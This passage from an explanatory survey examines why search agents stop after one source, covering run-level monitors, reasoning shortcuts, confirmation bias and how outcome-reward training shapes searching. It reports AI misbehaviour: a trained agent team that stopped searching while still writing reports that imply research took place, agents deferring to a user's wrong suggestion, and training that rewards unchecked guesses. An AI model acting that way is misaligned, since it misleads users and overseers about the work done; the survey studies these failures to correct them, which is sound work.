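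Llama's result on HotpotQA came entirely from the easy questions, where *r* was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones. The easy questions are comparisons, where stopping after one source does the most damage, but an agent can have a steady run length without reading about both items.

Much of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Runs that retrieve the same text will tend to have similar hidden states and behave similarly. Mehta and Datta compared several predictors of variation in run length:

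| What they compared | Correlation with variation in run length |
|---|---|
| Wording of the retrieved text | −0.63 |
| Which documents the runs retrieved | −0.40 |
| Hidden states at step 4 | −0.35 |
| Search queries | −0.24 |
| Length of the question | 0.10 (could be chance) |

The hidden states had no significant predictive value after controlling for the wording of the retrieved text. An evaluator can make a better prediction from the text in the log than from the hidden states.

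### Steady and wrong

Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that Llama usually got right with the 21 consistently wrong ones mentioned earlier. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. High similarity therefore doesn't show that an answer is correct.

The comparison may be less clear than it looks because the marking was strict. Llama scored 70% under the rule used for the main runs. It scored 92% in a later experiment with a rule that accepted more wordings, and only 4 of 100 questions were consistently wrong. Some of the 21 "wrong" questions may have been answered correctly in unexpected wording. If so, we would expect the groups to look alike.

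In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta tested whether making an agent commit would improve its work. They paused each run after step 3 and continued it in three ways. One continuation added an instruction to choose a strategy and not change it, one added neutral filler of the same length, and one added nothing.

| Text added after step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
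|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but the filler itself seems to have made the runs vary more than usual. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant after correction. Accuracy didn't improve, although at 92% it had little room to. With the instruction, the agent still gave wrong answers to all four questions it had consistently answered incorrectly without it.

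The filler also made hidden states more similar across runs without making behaviour more consistent, so the states can converge simply because the runs contain the same added text. Mehta and Datta advise against telling deployed agents to stick to their plan because this can reinforce a wrong interpretation. The risk is greatest for an agent that has read only A's price.

### Using partial runs to decide what to check

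The most practical result is a monitor that predicts from a few unfinished runs whether a question will produce unstable behaviour. With three runs, each taken as far as step 4, it reached an average AUROC of 0.81, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.68 to 0.94. An AUROC of 0.81 means the monitor ranks a randomly chosen unstable question above a randomly chosen stable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

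The method would probably score lower on ordinary questions. Its score rose to 0.97 with ten runs, but apparently on a test that included only the steadiest and least steady fifths of the questions. When Mehta and Datta also included the questions in between, the same method scored 0.73 with ten runs, and the best alternative scored 0.85.

A practitioner could use the monitor to pick out unstable questions and give them more runs, more evidence or a human reviewer. Stable questions would go to a separate check of whether the evidence settles the answer, such as the turn-by-turn labels described earlier.

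A monitor that reads the hidden state at step 4 would miss some early stops, because an agent that queries A and then answers has finished by step 2. The main analysis excluded six of the hard questions because too few of their runs reached step 4. Runs that end before step 4 should therefore go straight to the evidence check.

The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer models only through an online service generally don't provide. Comparing the retrieved text doesn't require this access. Even with access, the benefit may be small. In the June 2026 version of the study, Mehta and Datta reported that using hidden states to choose which questions to give extra runs helped only modestly on a harder benchmark, and that a simpler method based on the agent's outputs did just as well.

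Hidden states are less useful for deciding whether to abandon a particular run. Mehta and Datta tried to use them to predict which runs would be correct, but their scores were only between 0.34 and 0.56. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much better predictions of failure, including a score of 0.86 after one round of a text-based crafting game. But a high score across many tasks may only mean that the predictor detects which tasks are hard.

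*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only those success rates scores 0.90 across all 20 runs, yet it can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones on either task. In comparisons between runs of the same task, early predictors scored only 0.50–0.55. Abandoning runs became worthwhile at scores of roughly 0.84–0.93.

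The confidence an agent states at the end of a single run may be a useful warning sign, and it takes less compute than repeated runs. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to rate their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, no signal they tested, including these ratings, averaged above 0.60, partly because agents often changed direction later. The final rating averaged 0.85 and usually beat measures of agreement across eight runs. Mehta's HotpotQA study found the reverse, with agreement scoring 0.65–0.74 and stated confidence 0.48–0.55. The two studies used different models and tasks, so an evaluator would need to test both signals on the agent in question.

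## How single-source stopping relates to other reasoning shortcuts

An agent that answers "A" without reading B's price may have stopped too soon. It may also have remembered that A is usually cheap, followed a hint in the question, or settled on A before searching. Each is a reasoning shortcut, a way of reaching an answer that skips steps the task's designers intended. A fix for one shortcut can fail on another.

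### Answering from one passage

The best-known examples of reasoning shortcuts are older than search agents. In one version of HotpotQA, the model receives the two Wikipedia passages that a question is supposed to need, along with eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each passage separately, could not combine them, and took its answer from the passage it rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, when the best systems scored about 70.

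One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. Readers are meant to learn from the reserve's passage that the animal is the bonobo, then look up the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten passages describes an animal, so they can find the answer without reading about the reserve. Graduate students could take such shortcuts too. They scored 87 with all ten passages and 82 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two that were supposed to be necessary. Only 27 of 100 questions of this type, in which one passage leads to the next, needed both passages.

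Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, checked whether ordinary models relied on the shortcut. In one question, the model must say what a football-statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. It can find "World's Best Goalkeeper" by matching the body and the year, without working out who the father is. They added decoy documents, such as one in which the same body votes someone else "World's Best Defender". The share of exactly correct answers fell from 42% to 27%. After training on examples with decoys, the model got 38% right on the decoy test.

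Stopping after one passage is sometimes justified. In 26 of the 100 questions that Min and colleagues classified, part of the question was redundant and one passage settled the answer. In another 35, one passage was enough only because the distractor passages were weak. An agent on the open web can't assume that the first plausible answer it finds is the right one. When the single-passage model had to work from all of Wikipedia, its score dropped to 38, although poor retrieval caused some of that drop.

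This shortcut mostly fails on comparison questions, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The single-passage model scored 54 on these questions, close to chance. Jiang and Bansal added no decoys to them because they already required both documents.

An agent can still answer correctly by chance without reading every source it needs. If the answer to "Is A cheaper than B?" is "yes" in half of a test's tasks, an agent that reads only A's price and always answers "yes" gets half of them right. It does even better if the question is "Do both suppliers charge under $600?" and each supplier is equally likely to be above or below that figure. Half the time A is above $600, and its price alone shows that the answer is "no". The rest of the time the answer depends on B's price, and a guess is right half the time. The agent scores 75%, although it lacked sufficient evidence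 in half the tasks.

An evaluator can remove this advantage by asking each question twice, once with B's price below A's and once with it above, and giving credit only when both answers are right. An agent that never reads B gives the same answer both times and scores zero.

Later benchmarks use similar methods. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) compares the full route to an answer with a shortcut straight to the last step. If a model completes each of *k* steps with probability *p*, the full route succeeds with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. The shortcut succeeds with a probability *r* that doesn't depend on the number of steps. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, the full route works 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is more reliable. A good test needs *r* to be lower than *p<sup>k</sup>*.

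Trivedi and colleagues built long questions out of short ones, with each later step depending on an earlier answer. To test that dependence, they blanked out the earlier answer and discarded the step if a trained model could still answer it. For example, the second step of "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", which becomes "Who succeeded ___?" Only 26.5% of later steps passed this test. A single-passage model scored about 30 points lower on the resulting questions than on earlier datasets. Each question also had an unanswerable twin with one necessary fact missing, and a model earned credit only if it correctly identified which of the two it could answer.

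*Demystifying deep search* (2025) applies the idea to agents. Its benchmark, WebDetective, uses a closed copy of Wikipedia in which an agent can discover each link in a chain only from the page before it. An automatic check confirmed that a strong model could answer when given the full chain but not when any one link was removed. OpenAI's o3-Pro did best of the 25 models tested, answering 56% of the 200 questions correctly. GPT-5 found or already knew the necessary facts for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. It also rarely declined to answer when it lacked the facts, scoring 9% on a measure of appropriate refusal, compared with 54% for the best model. These models are now old, but the benchmark's design still lets an evaluator tell whether an agent lacked the evidence or had it and misused it.

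### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

An agent can search for a long time and still get its answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. With all tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average was 38.9%.

A second test used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The models had a working search tool, but the experimenters had removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. Average success over four attempts fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the search tool. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

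*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the drop as evidence that agents use search to confirm their own guesses and struggle when they can't find confirmation. That is plausible, but the misleading documents may also have led some agents to abandon correct answers. An agent that declined to give an unconfirmed answer would also have received no credit, even though declining may be the better behaviour.

The agents' queries are more direct evidence. In every model tested, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document supporting the correct answer, the agent used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time. Starting a search from a guess can be reasonable, but these agents often failed to change direction when they found something better.

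To reduce the role of memory, the study introduces 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored about 25–40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort on both.

In the supplier task, an agent might query only A because it remembers B as expensive. Memory causes the single-source stopping here, since the remembered price replaces the second query. If the agent instead queried both suppliers but skimmed B's page and answered "A" as it had already planned, the error would still come from memory, but the agent would not have stopped at one source.

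### Fixing the answer before reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer and then produce reasoning that leads to it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a question from a user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other six.

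Extended thinking barely helped. With it, the model still recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled runs, depending on the instructions, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs with thinking. In one run, the reasoning briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, then went back to comparing speed, weather and effort. Stating in the prompt that the car was in the user's driveway didn't fix the problem either.

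The apparent benefit of thinking in Jo's first results, where error rates were as low as 45%, disappeared when Jo raised the output limit from 1,024 tokens to 4,096. Under the lower limit, 31 of the 35 thinking runs without a recommendation had run out of tokens mid-thought.

These errors alone don't prove that the answer came first. A model that misread the question as one about convenience could still arrive at "walk" by reasoning from that misreading. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to predict the recommendation from Qwen's state just before Qwen wrote it. The prediction was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% for unrelated text. It was also "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive". This evidence is preliminary because it covers one model and one question, and because the second model's accuracy on a basic check rose from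 2 of 16 to 11 of 16 when Jo reworded the query.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured early commitment on a larger scale. They cut each chain of reasoning at 11 evenly spaced points from start to end and had the model answer immediately at each. Confidence at a given point is the share of answers at that point that match the final answer. If confidence rises steadily, the reasoning probably contributed to the answer, whereas high confidence from the start means the answer was probably set before the reasoning began.

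Gai and colleagues summarized each run with Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and position in the chain, which is 1 if confidence rises at every step. They labelled runs below 0.4 prematurely confident. A separate model then counted logical flaws in the reasoning:

| Test | Flaws per prematurely confident run | Flaws per other run |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
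| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law-school admission questions (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on the common-sense questions and small on the science questions and stories. Wrong answers don't fully explain this, because even among correct answers to the common-sense questions, with a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of prematurely confident runs contained a reasoning flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. Still, early confidence is not a fault in itself, because a model that knows the answer to an easy question should be confident immediately.

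Zhang, Liu and colleagues define a shortcut more strictly in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026). In one setting, they put a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is a certain number. They count a run as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. Early confidence separated shortcuts from sound reasoning moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics and 0.64 in code for one small model. The model's ratings of its own confidence scored 0.76 in mathematics but only 0.33 in code, worse than guessing.

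All of these models had the facts they needed in the prompt or could work them out. In the supplier task, B's price is somewhere the agent hasn't looked, so more thinking can help only if it leads to another query. The two problems can also occur together. If an agent already favours "A" before its first query, it has little reason to look at B.

### Answering a question that lacks necessary facts

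A model may answer simply because someone asked. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 of 500 multiple-choice questions, kept the other 250 intact as a control, and told the models that they could abstain. On the questions without a correct option, a prompt that encouraged abstaining cut the five models' average rate of answering from about 70% to 48%. For four of the models, it lowered accuracy on the intact questions by only about one percentage point. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most on the questions without a correct option but lost more accuracy on the intact ones.

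In another part of the study, the models gave inappropriate answers in 30% of 861 realistic health conversations. When details were missing, they answered anyway in 73–96% of cases if nothing suggested danger, but in only 5–36% if the case looked urgent. The models could evidently withhold an answer, but they did so mainly in response to signs of danger.

These conversations resemble the supplier task more closely than the multiple-choice questions do, because the model could have asked the patient for the missing details. The study's 78% failure rate on 191 adversarial queries is less relevant, because many of those failures involved going along with an unsafe request rather than stopping a search too early.

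*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* connects this behaviour to searching. The study gave 32 models 20 blood-cancer cases in three rounds and let them request test results. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they often skipped the molecular tests that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69, though this may be because more capable models both request more information and reason better.

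The models' written reasoning showed little sign of the problem. About 91% of the reasoning traces met a published standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, and reviewers found errors in only 9%. Similarly, a doctor can reason well from the available results without noticing that an important test is missing.

The study also reports that 66% of diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete after the first round were still so at the end. This is weaker evidence that models stick to their first idea than it seems, because the last round required a more exact diagnosis. Of the diagnoses that were correct at first, 51% no longer met the standard in the last round.

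### Choosing queries that can't prove the answer wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by showing people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asking them to discover the rule they followed. People could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit the rule. Many guessed "even numbers rising by two" and tested it with triples such as 8, 10, 12. The true rule was any three rising numbers, so all of these triples fit.

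*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested 11 model set-ups on a similar game. Those that proposed more triples contradicting their own guess found the rule more often. Prompts that encouraged the model to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six set-ups with extended thinking.

In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), the hidden rule is a category such as "animal", and the first examples come from a narrower one such as "vertebrate". Across 12 models, those that ran a larger share of confirming tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). But Bertolazzi and colleagues point out that a test can disprove a guess even when the model expects the test to succeed. If the guess is "any rising numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers rising by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks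 the rule. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, the starting guess is usually too narrow, so confirming tests rarely help.

The same reasoning applies to the supplier task. Querying B is useful even if the agent fully expects a higher price, because the result could change the answer. Rechecking A's price on a site that copies A can't change it.

The best test on search agents is in Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The agent had eight tool calls to search and open documents. In one version, the user just asked a question. In the other, the user also suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

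Xiao and Yu recorded whether evidence against the suggestion appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the final answer was correct. Six of the nine models they compared became significantly less accurate after the wrong suggestion:

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in runs where opposing evidence appeared | Fall in runs where the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
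| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the user's wrong answer in about 45% of the runs in which it had opened evidence against that answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

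Only the failures to find or open the evidence resemble single-source stopping. Even those may be partly due to the search tool, which matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name would tend to return documents about that name. The agents may also have been deferring to the user, which is a different problem from favouring their own guess. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own first guess.

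### Telling the shortcuts apart

Suppose A charges $500, B charges $530, and an agent asked which is cheaper has answered "A". The simplest way to test whether the answer depends on B's price is to lower that price to $470 and run the task again. An agent that read and used B's price should switch to "B". If it still answers "A", its answer doesn't depend on B's price, but any of the shortcuts described so far could be the reason.

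Three other changes help to identify the cause. The evaluator can remove the tools and tell the agent that it may decline, list B before A, or give the agent B's lower price before it answers. The table gives the most likely result for each cause, along with one further check:

| Why the agent answered "A" | Without tools | With B listed first | With B's lower price supplied | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
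| It stopped after one source | Declines or guesses | "B" | "B" | See whether it queried B |
| It matched a phrase such as "lowest prices" on A's page | Declines or guesses | "A" | Probably "B" | Put the phrase on both pages |
| It remembered A as cheaper | "A" | "A" | "B", or "A" if it trusts its memory more | Give the suppliers invented names |
| It chose A before reasoning | "A" | "A" | Often "A" | Ask for an answer before the first query |
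| It followed the user's suggestion of A | Probably "A" | Probably "A" | "B", unless it dismisses the evidence | Remove the suggestion |
| It answers whatever it is asked | "A" or "B" | "A" or "B" | "B" | Make B's price unavailable |

These are predictions, and each version needs several attempts. The causes can also combine. For example, an agent may remember A as cheap and stop as soon as A's page seems to confirm it.

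Xiao and Yu tested whether the order of search results affects a model's answers. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of ten models. The result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, was unclear because too many responses were missing.

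Order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models when they received all the evidence in full and had no search tool. This suggests that order mattered mainly through what the agents chose to open and when they stopped. The comparison isn't exact, because the version without search included more evidence and arranged the remaining documents differently. In the search version, the agents had only three tool calls and conflicting documents, so declining to choose was often reasonable. GLM-5 declined in 89% of runs.

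The record of which documents a model opened also helps distinguish failing to open the right document from failing to use it. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. Supplying the missing document would probably fix many of its errors. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs where it opened the right document, so supplying that document again would be less likely to help.

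The most informative test for choosing a remedy is to give the agent evidence and see whether it changes its answer. In Bronder's replays, Qwen3-32B withdrew its unsupported answers once it saw evidence against them, which is the expected result if its only fault was failing to look. The test also needs a control in which the agent receives an empty reply, as in those replays.

### One cause or several

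Some evidence supports a common cause. Early confidence accompanies both flawed reasoning and reliance on hints, and it would also explain why an agent stops after one query. A remedy can also carry over from one task to another. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to imitate the behaviour that their prompts had produced in the number game, the models also got better at a different rule-discovery task and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. Training that rewards only the final answer could encourage all of these shortcuts.

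But these shortcuts may have different causes even if they all show early confidence. Any model that skips the remaining evidence will appear to have decided early, whether it relied on memory, a hint or the first search result.

The case for several causes is stronger, because the shortcuts don't increase and decrease together. Opus 5 was 26 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer when the wrong document came first, yet a wrong suggestion from the user had no detectable effect on it. In the number game, turning on extended thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success at finding the rule from 33% to 41%. The model also showed more confirmation bias, as the number of tests contradicting its guess fell from 50 to 14 for every 100 that agreed with it.

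The same remedy can also affect agents differently. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer, GLM-5's accuracy after a wrong suggestion rose by 30.1 percentage points, although it opened opposing evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Xiao and Yu treat these trials as exploratory, but the results are a reason not to assume that one instruction will help every agent.

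The shortcuts may still have a common origin in training. Researchers could test this by training a model not to use one shortcut and then measuring all the others, as Jhaveri and colleagues have begun to do. Someone repairing a particular agent doesn't need to wait for that result, because they can find out whether another query would help by giving the agent B's price.

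## How training produces early stopping and how it can correct it

Under an outcome reward, a lucky guess after one query earns as much as an answer the agent has checked. This doesn't by itself make early stopping more common. But checking a guess that is already right adds no reward, so even a small disadvantage to searching can lead training to favor stopping early.

### How an unchecked answer can win

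Suppose a developer trains an agent to say whether supplier A or B is cheaper, and A is cheaper on 80% of the training orders. An agent that queries only A and always answers "A" earns an average reward of 0.8. An agent that queries both is right whenever it finishes, but its runs are longer, and a run that exceeds the limit on text or tool calls earns no reward. If a quarter of its runs exceed the limit, its average reward is 0.75.

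Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the agent several times on each question and compares the rewards. Run *i* receives the advantage

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes everything the model wrote in a run, including a decision to answer without querying B, more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

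Take eight runs on one order. Four query only A, and four query both suppliers, but one of those four exceeds the limit. The advantages are:

| Cheaper supplier | Runs that query only A | Runs that query both and finish | Run that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% of orders) | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| B (20% of orders) | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Averaged over all orders, runs that query only A have an advantage of +0.15 and runs that query both sources have an advantage of −0.15, so training pushes the agent to stop after one source.

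If no run exceeded the limit, all eight would earn 1 when A is cheaper, so training would favour neither stopping early nor checking. When B is cheaper, only the runs that queried both would earn 1, so training would favour checking. Lucky answers weaken the training signal for checking, but training discourages checking only when something else lowers the reward for it.

### Agents that learned to search less

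In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 difficult search questions. Any run over 64,000 tokens received zero reward. Tool calls fell at first, which the paper attributes to the agents learning to stay within the limit. Under a plain outcome reward, tool calls then rose slightly before falling again. The larger agent tended to answer once it found a candidate that fitted the last few clues in a question, without checking the other clues.

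On questions that every version of the larger agent could solve, outcome training reduced the average number of pages cited from 3.8 to 3.5. This drop is small, and an agent may read pages it doesn't cite, so results at a longer token limit are better evidence of a learned habit. Outcome training raised scores in all eight combinations of model and benchmark at the original limit, but lowered them in four when the limit was doubled to 128,000 tokens at test time. On the BrowseComp benchmark, it raised the larger model's score from 12.2% to 16.0% at the original limit but lowered it from 20.5% to 18.9% at the longer one. The model had apparently learned to work in a way that suited the shorter limit and made poor use of the extra tokens.

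A more extreme case comes from Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*. They trained a team in which a leader assigns subtasks, searchers look things up and write reports, and an answerer gives the final answer. One language model plays all three roles. In one experimental variant, the searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer was correct. Sun and colleagues tested it on the same 1,000 questions every hundred training steps:

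| Training step | Runs with no search | Correct answers | Runs that gave a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 27.0% | 64.8% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 30.9% | 78.8% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 26.0% | 49.9% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 21.8% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 19.2% | 99.5% |

Within a hundred steps, the team stopped searching. In a later test of 20,000 runs, it never searched, yet more than 99% of the runs contained reports from the searchers. Someone who read the reports without checking the tool calls could easily have believed that research had taken place.

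The last column suggests that the collapse happened partly because searching had only a small lead over answering from memory. At step 300, about 52% of the runs that finished were correct, but half the runs didn't finish, so searching produced a correct answer only 26% of the time. Answering from memory succeeded 22% of the time and nearly always finished. Training may have erased even that small lead, because the answerer produced five candidate answers per request during training and the team earned full marks if any was right. Five guesses help an agent without evidence more than they help one that has found the answer. This explanation is conjecture, and Sun and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

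### Agents that learned to search more

Outcome rewards can also make agents search more. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with an outcome reward. By step 50, almost every run included a search, even when the model already knew the answer. The share of searches made after the agent had enough evidence rose to about half. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 2.94 searches per question across seven benchmarks. The SeekBench comparison described earlier also found that trained agents answered without good evidence less often than the untrained model.

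An obvious remedy for over-search is to deduct a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every search. When Tang and colleagues tried this, searching dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of ordinary outcome training, and training collapsed at around step 250. The deduction was the same whether a search found the missing fact or repeated a known one, so the agent could raise its reward by cutting useful searches along with redundant ones.

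GRPO may greatly amplify the effect of a small deduction. If every run in a group answers correctly, their rewards differ only in the deductions. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes them as large as the difference between right and wrong answers in another group. A deduction of 0.05 can therefore affect training as much as a wrong answer, at least on questions the agent usually gets right. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the collapse they observed.

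### What might decide the direction

An agent can search too much and too little in the same run, for example by looking up A's price three times and never querying B, so these results are compatible. But the average amount of searching rose in one study and fell in the other two, and explanations for that difference are still conjecture.

The most plausible explanation is how much room the agents had for long runs. Zhang and colleagues used questions that take many tool calls, so long runs could exceed the limit. Tang and colleagues used easier questions, on which agents averaged two to three searches out of a permitted five, so an extra search rarely put them over the limit.

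The agents also searched different amounts before this training. Zhang and colleagues began with models that had already learned to imitate long searches, so there was plenty of searching to cut. Tang and colleagues began with general-purpose models that often didn't search at all and could become more accurate by starting to search. Outcome training might move both kinds of agent towards whatever amount of searching earns the most reward under the limit.

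An agent probably also has more reason to guess when choosing between two suppliers, where it has a good chance of being right, than when answering an obscure question with thousands of possible answers. Sun and colleagues point out that when agents search as a team, an outcome reward treats all the searchers in a run alike, even if the leader never passes on some of their reports, so a useful search may go unrewarded.

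The three studies differ in all these respects at once. A cleaner experiment would train the same model on the same questions under a short limit and a long one, then compare how often it skipped evidence it needed.

### Measuring under-search and over-search

Developers have to measure either error before they can correct it. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a run into steps, each of which settles one part of the question with or without a search. A search step is over-search if the model could have reached the same answer from its own knowledge and the earlier steps. A step without a search is under-search if its answer is wrong.

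To measure over-search, Wu and colleagues cut each run just before a search, told the model to answer from its own knowledge, and had another model judge whether the answer matched the one it gave after searching. To measure under-search, they had GPT-4o answer the same part of the question and counted the step as an error if the agent's answer differed. Two agents that developers had trained with reinforcement learning had these rates:

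| Agent | Over-search (share of search steps) | Under-search (share of steps without a search) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63.0% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |

The two columns have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly. A 63% under-search rate also doesn't mean that the agent stopped too soon in 63% of runs.

The definitions are also a poor match for premature commitment. If an agent reads A's total and concludes that A is cheaper without checking B's, that counts as under-search only if B turns out to cost less, so a lucky guess isn't counted. Arithmetic errors are counted, although another search wouldn't fix them. The over-search measure is a bigger problem for encouraging cross-checking. If the model remembers B's total as $530 and a search confirms it, the query counts as unnecessary, even though the price might have changed.

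The same study also compared the number of searches in each run with the number of steps the question needs, which the MuSiQue dataset provides. This measure is cruder but closer to single-source stopping. R1-Searcher made fewer searches than there were steps in 21.8% of runs, and 87% of those runs ended in a wrong answer, compared with 68% of runs where the two numbers matched.

Wu and colleagues also propose a change to the reward. A run earns 1 only if its answer is correct and the model assigned a probability above 0.4 to every token of its search queries, which they treat as a sign that it was confident about the need to search. In a 3-billion-parameter model, under-search fell from 42.0% with ordinary GRPO training to 34.7% with this reward, and over-search fell from 21.1% to 19.9%. The change adds little work, since the trainer needs only an answer key and the model's token probabilities.

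It also lets a model avoid the confidence requirement by guessing from memory, because a run with no searches has no queries to test. That may be why a model trained this way from the start failed to learn to search well, and Wu and colleagues had to begin with an agent that could already search well.

### Penalizing only the surplus searches

Tang and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with one that depends on the question. During training, the agent attempts each question four times without search and four times with it. The algorithm then sorts the question:

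- If at least two attempts without search are correct, it treats search as unnecessary and deducts 0.05 for every search.
- If none of those attempts is correct but at least one attempt with search is, it deducts 0.05 only for searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct run.
- Otherwise, it deducts nothing.

The deductions apply only to fully correct answers, and they begin only after the agent's accuracy has stopped improving under a plain outcome reward. When Tang and colleagues applied the deductions from the start, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

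For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method reduced searches from 2.94 to 0.97 per question, while accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 48.7%. Accuracy barely changed on the three benchmarks that mostly require a single fact. Among the four that require several facts, it fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but rose by 0.8 on the other. This suggests that the method removed some searches the agent needed, although a newer model improved by 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

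A trainer needs an answer key and enough computing power for eight attempts per question, but no separate judge. The method's weakness is that it uses correct answers to determine how much evidence was necessary. With two suppliers, a model that guesses at random gets at least two of four attempts right 69% of the time, so the algorithm would usually classify the question as needing no search. Exactly one guess is right another 25% of the time, and the algorithm then deducts nothing. It can treat search as necessary only in the remaining 6% of cases. Even then, one lucky run that queried only supplier A sets the standard at one search, so every correct run that also queried B loses 0.05. A method designed to reduce unnecessary searching could therefore train models to stop after one source on comparison tasks. Trainers could remove most of this risk by asking each question in two versions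 with opposite answers and classifying search as unnecessary only if the model succeeds on both.

### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

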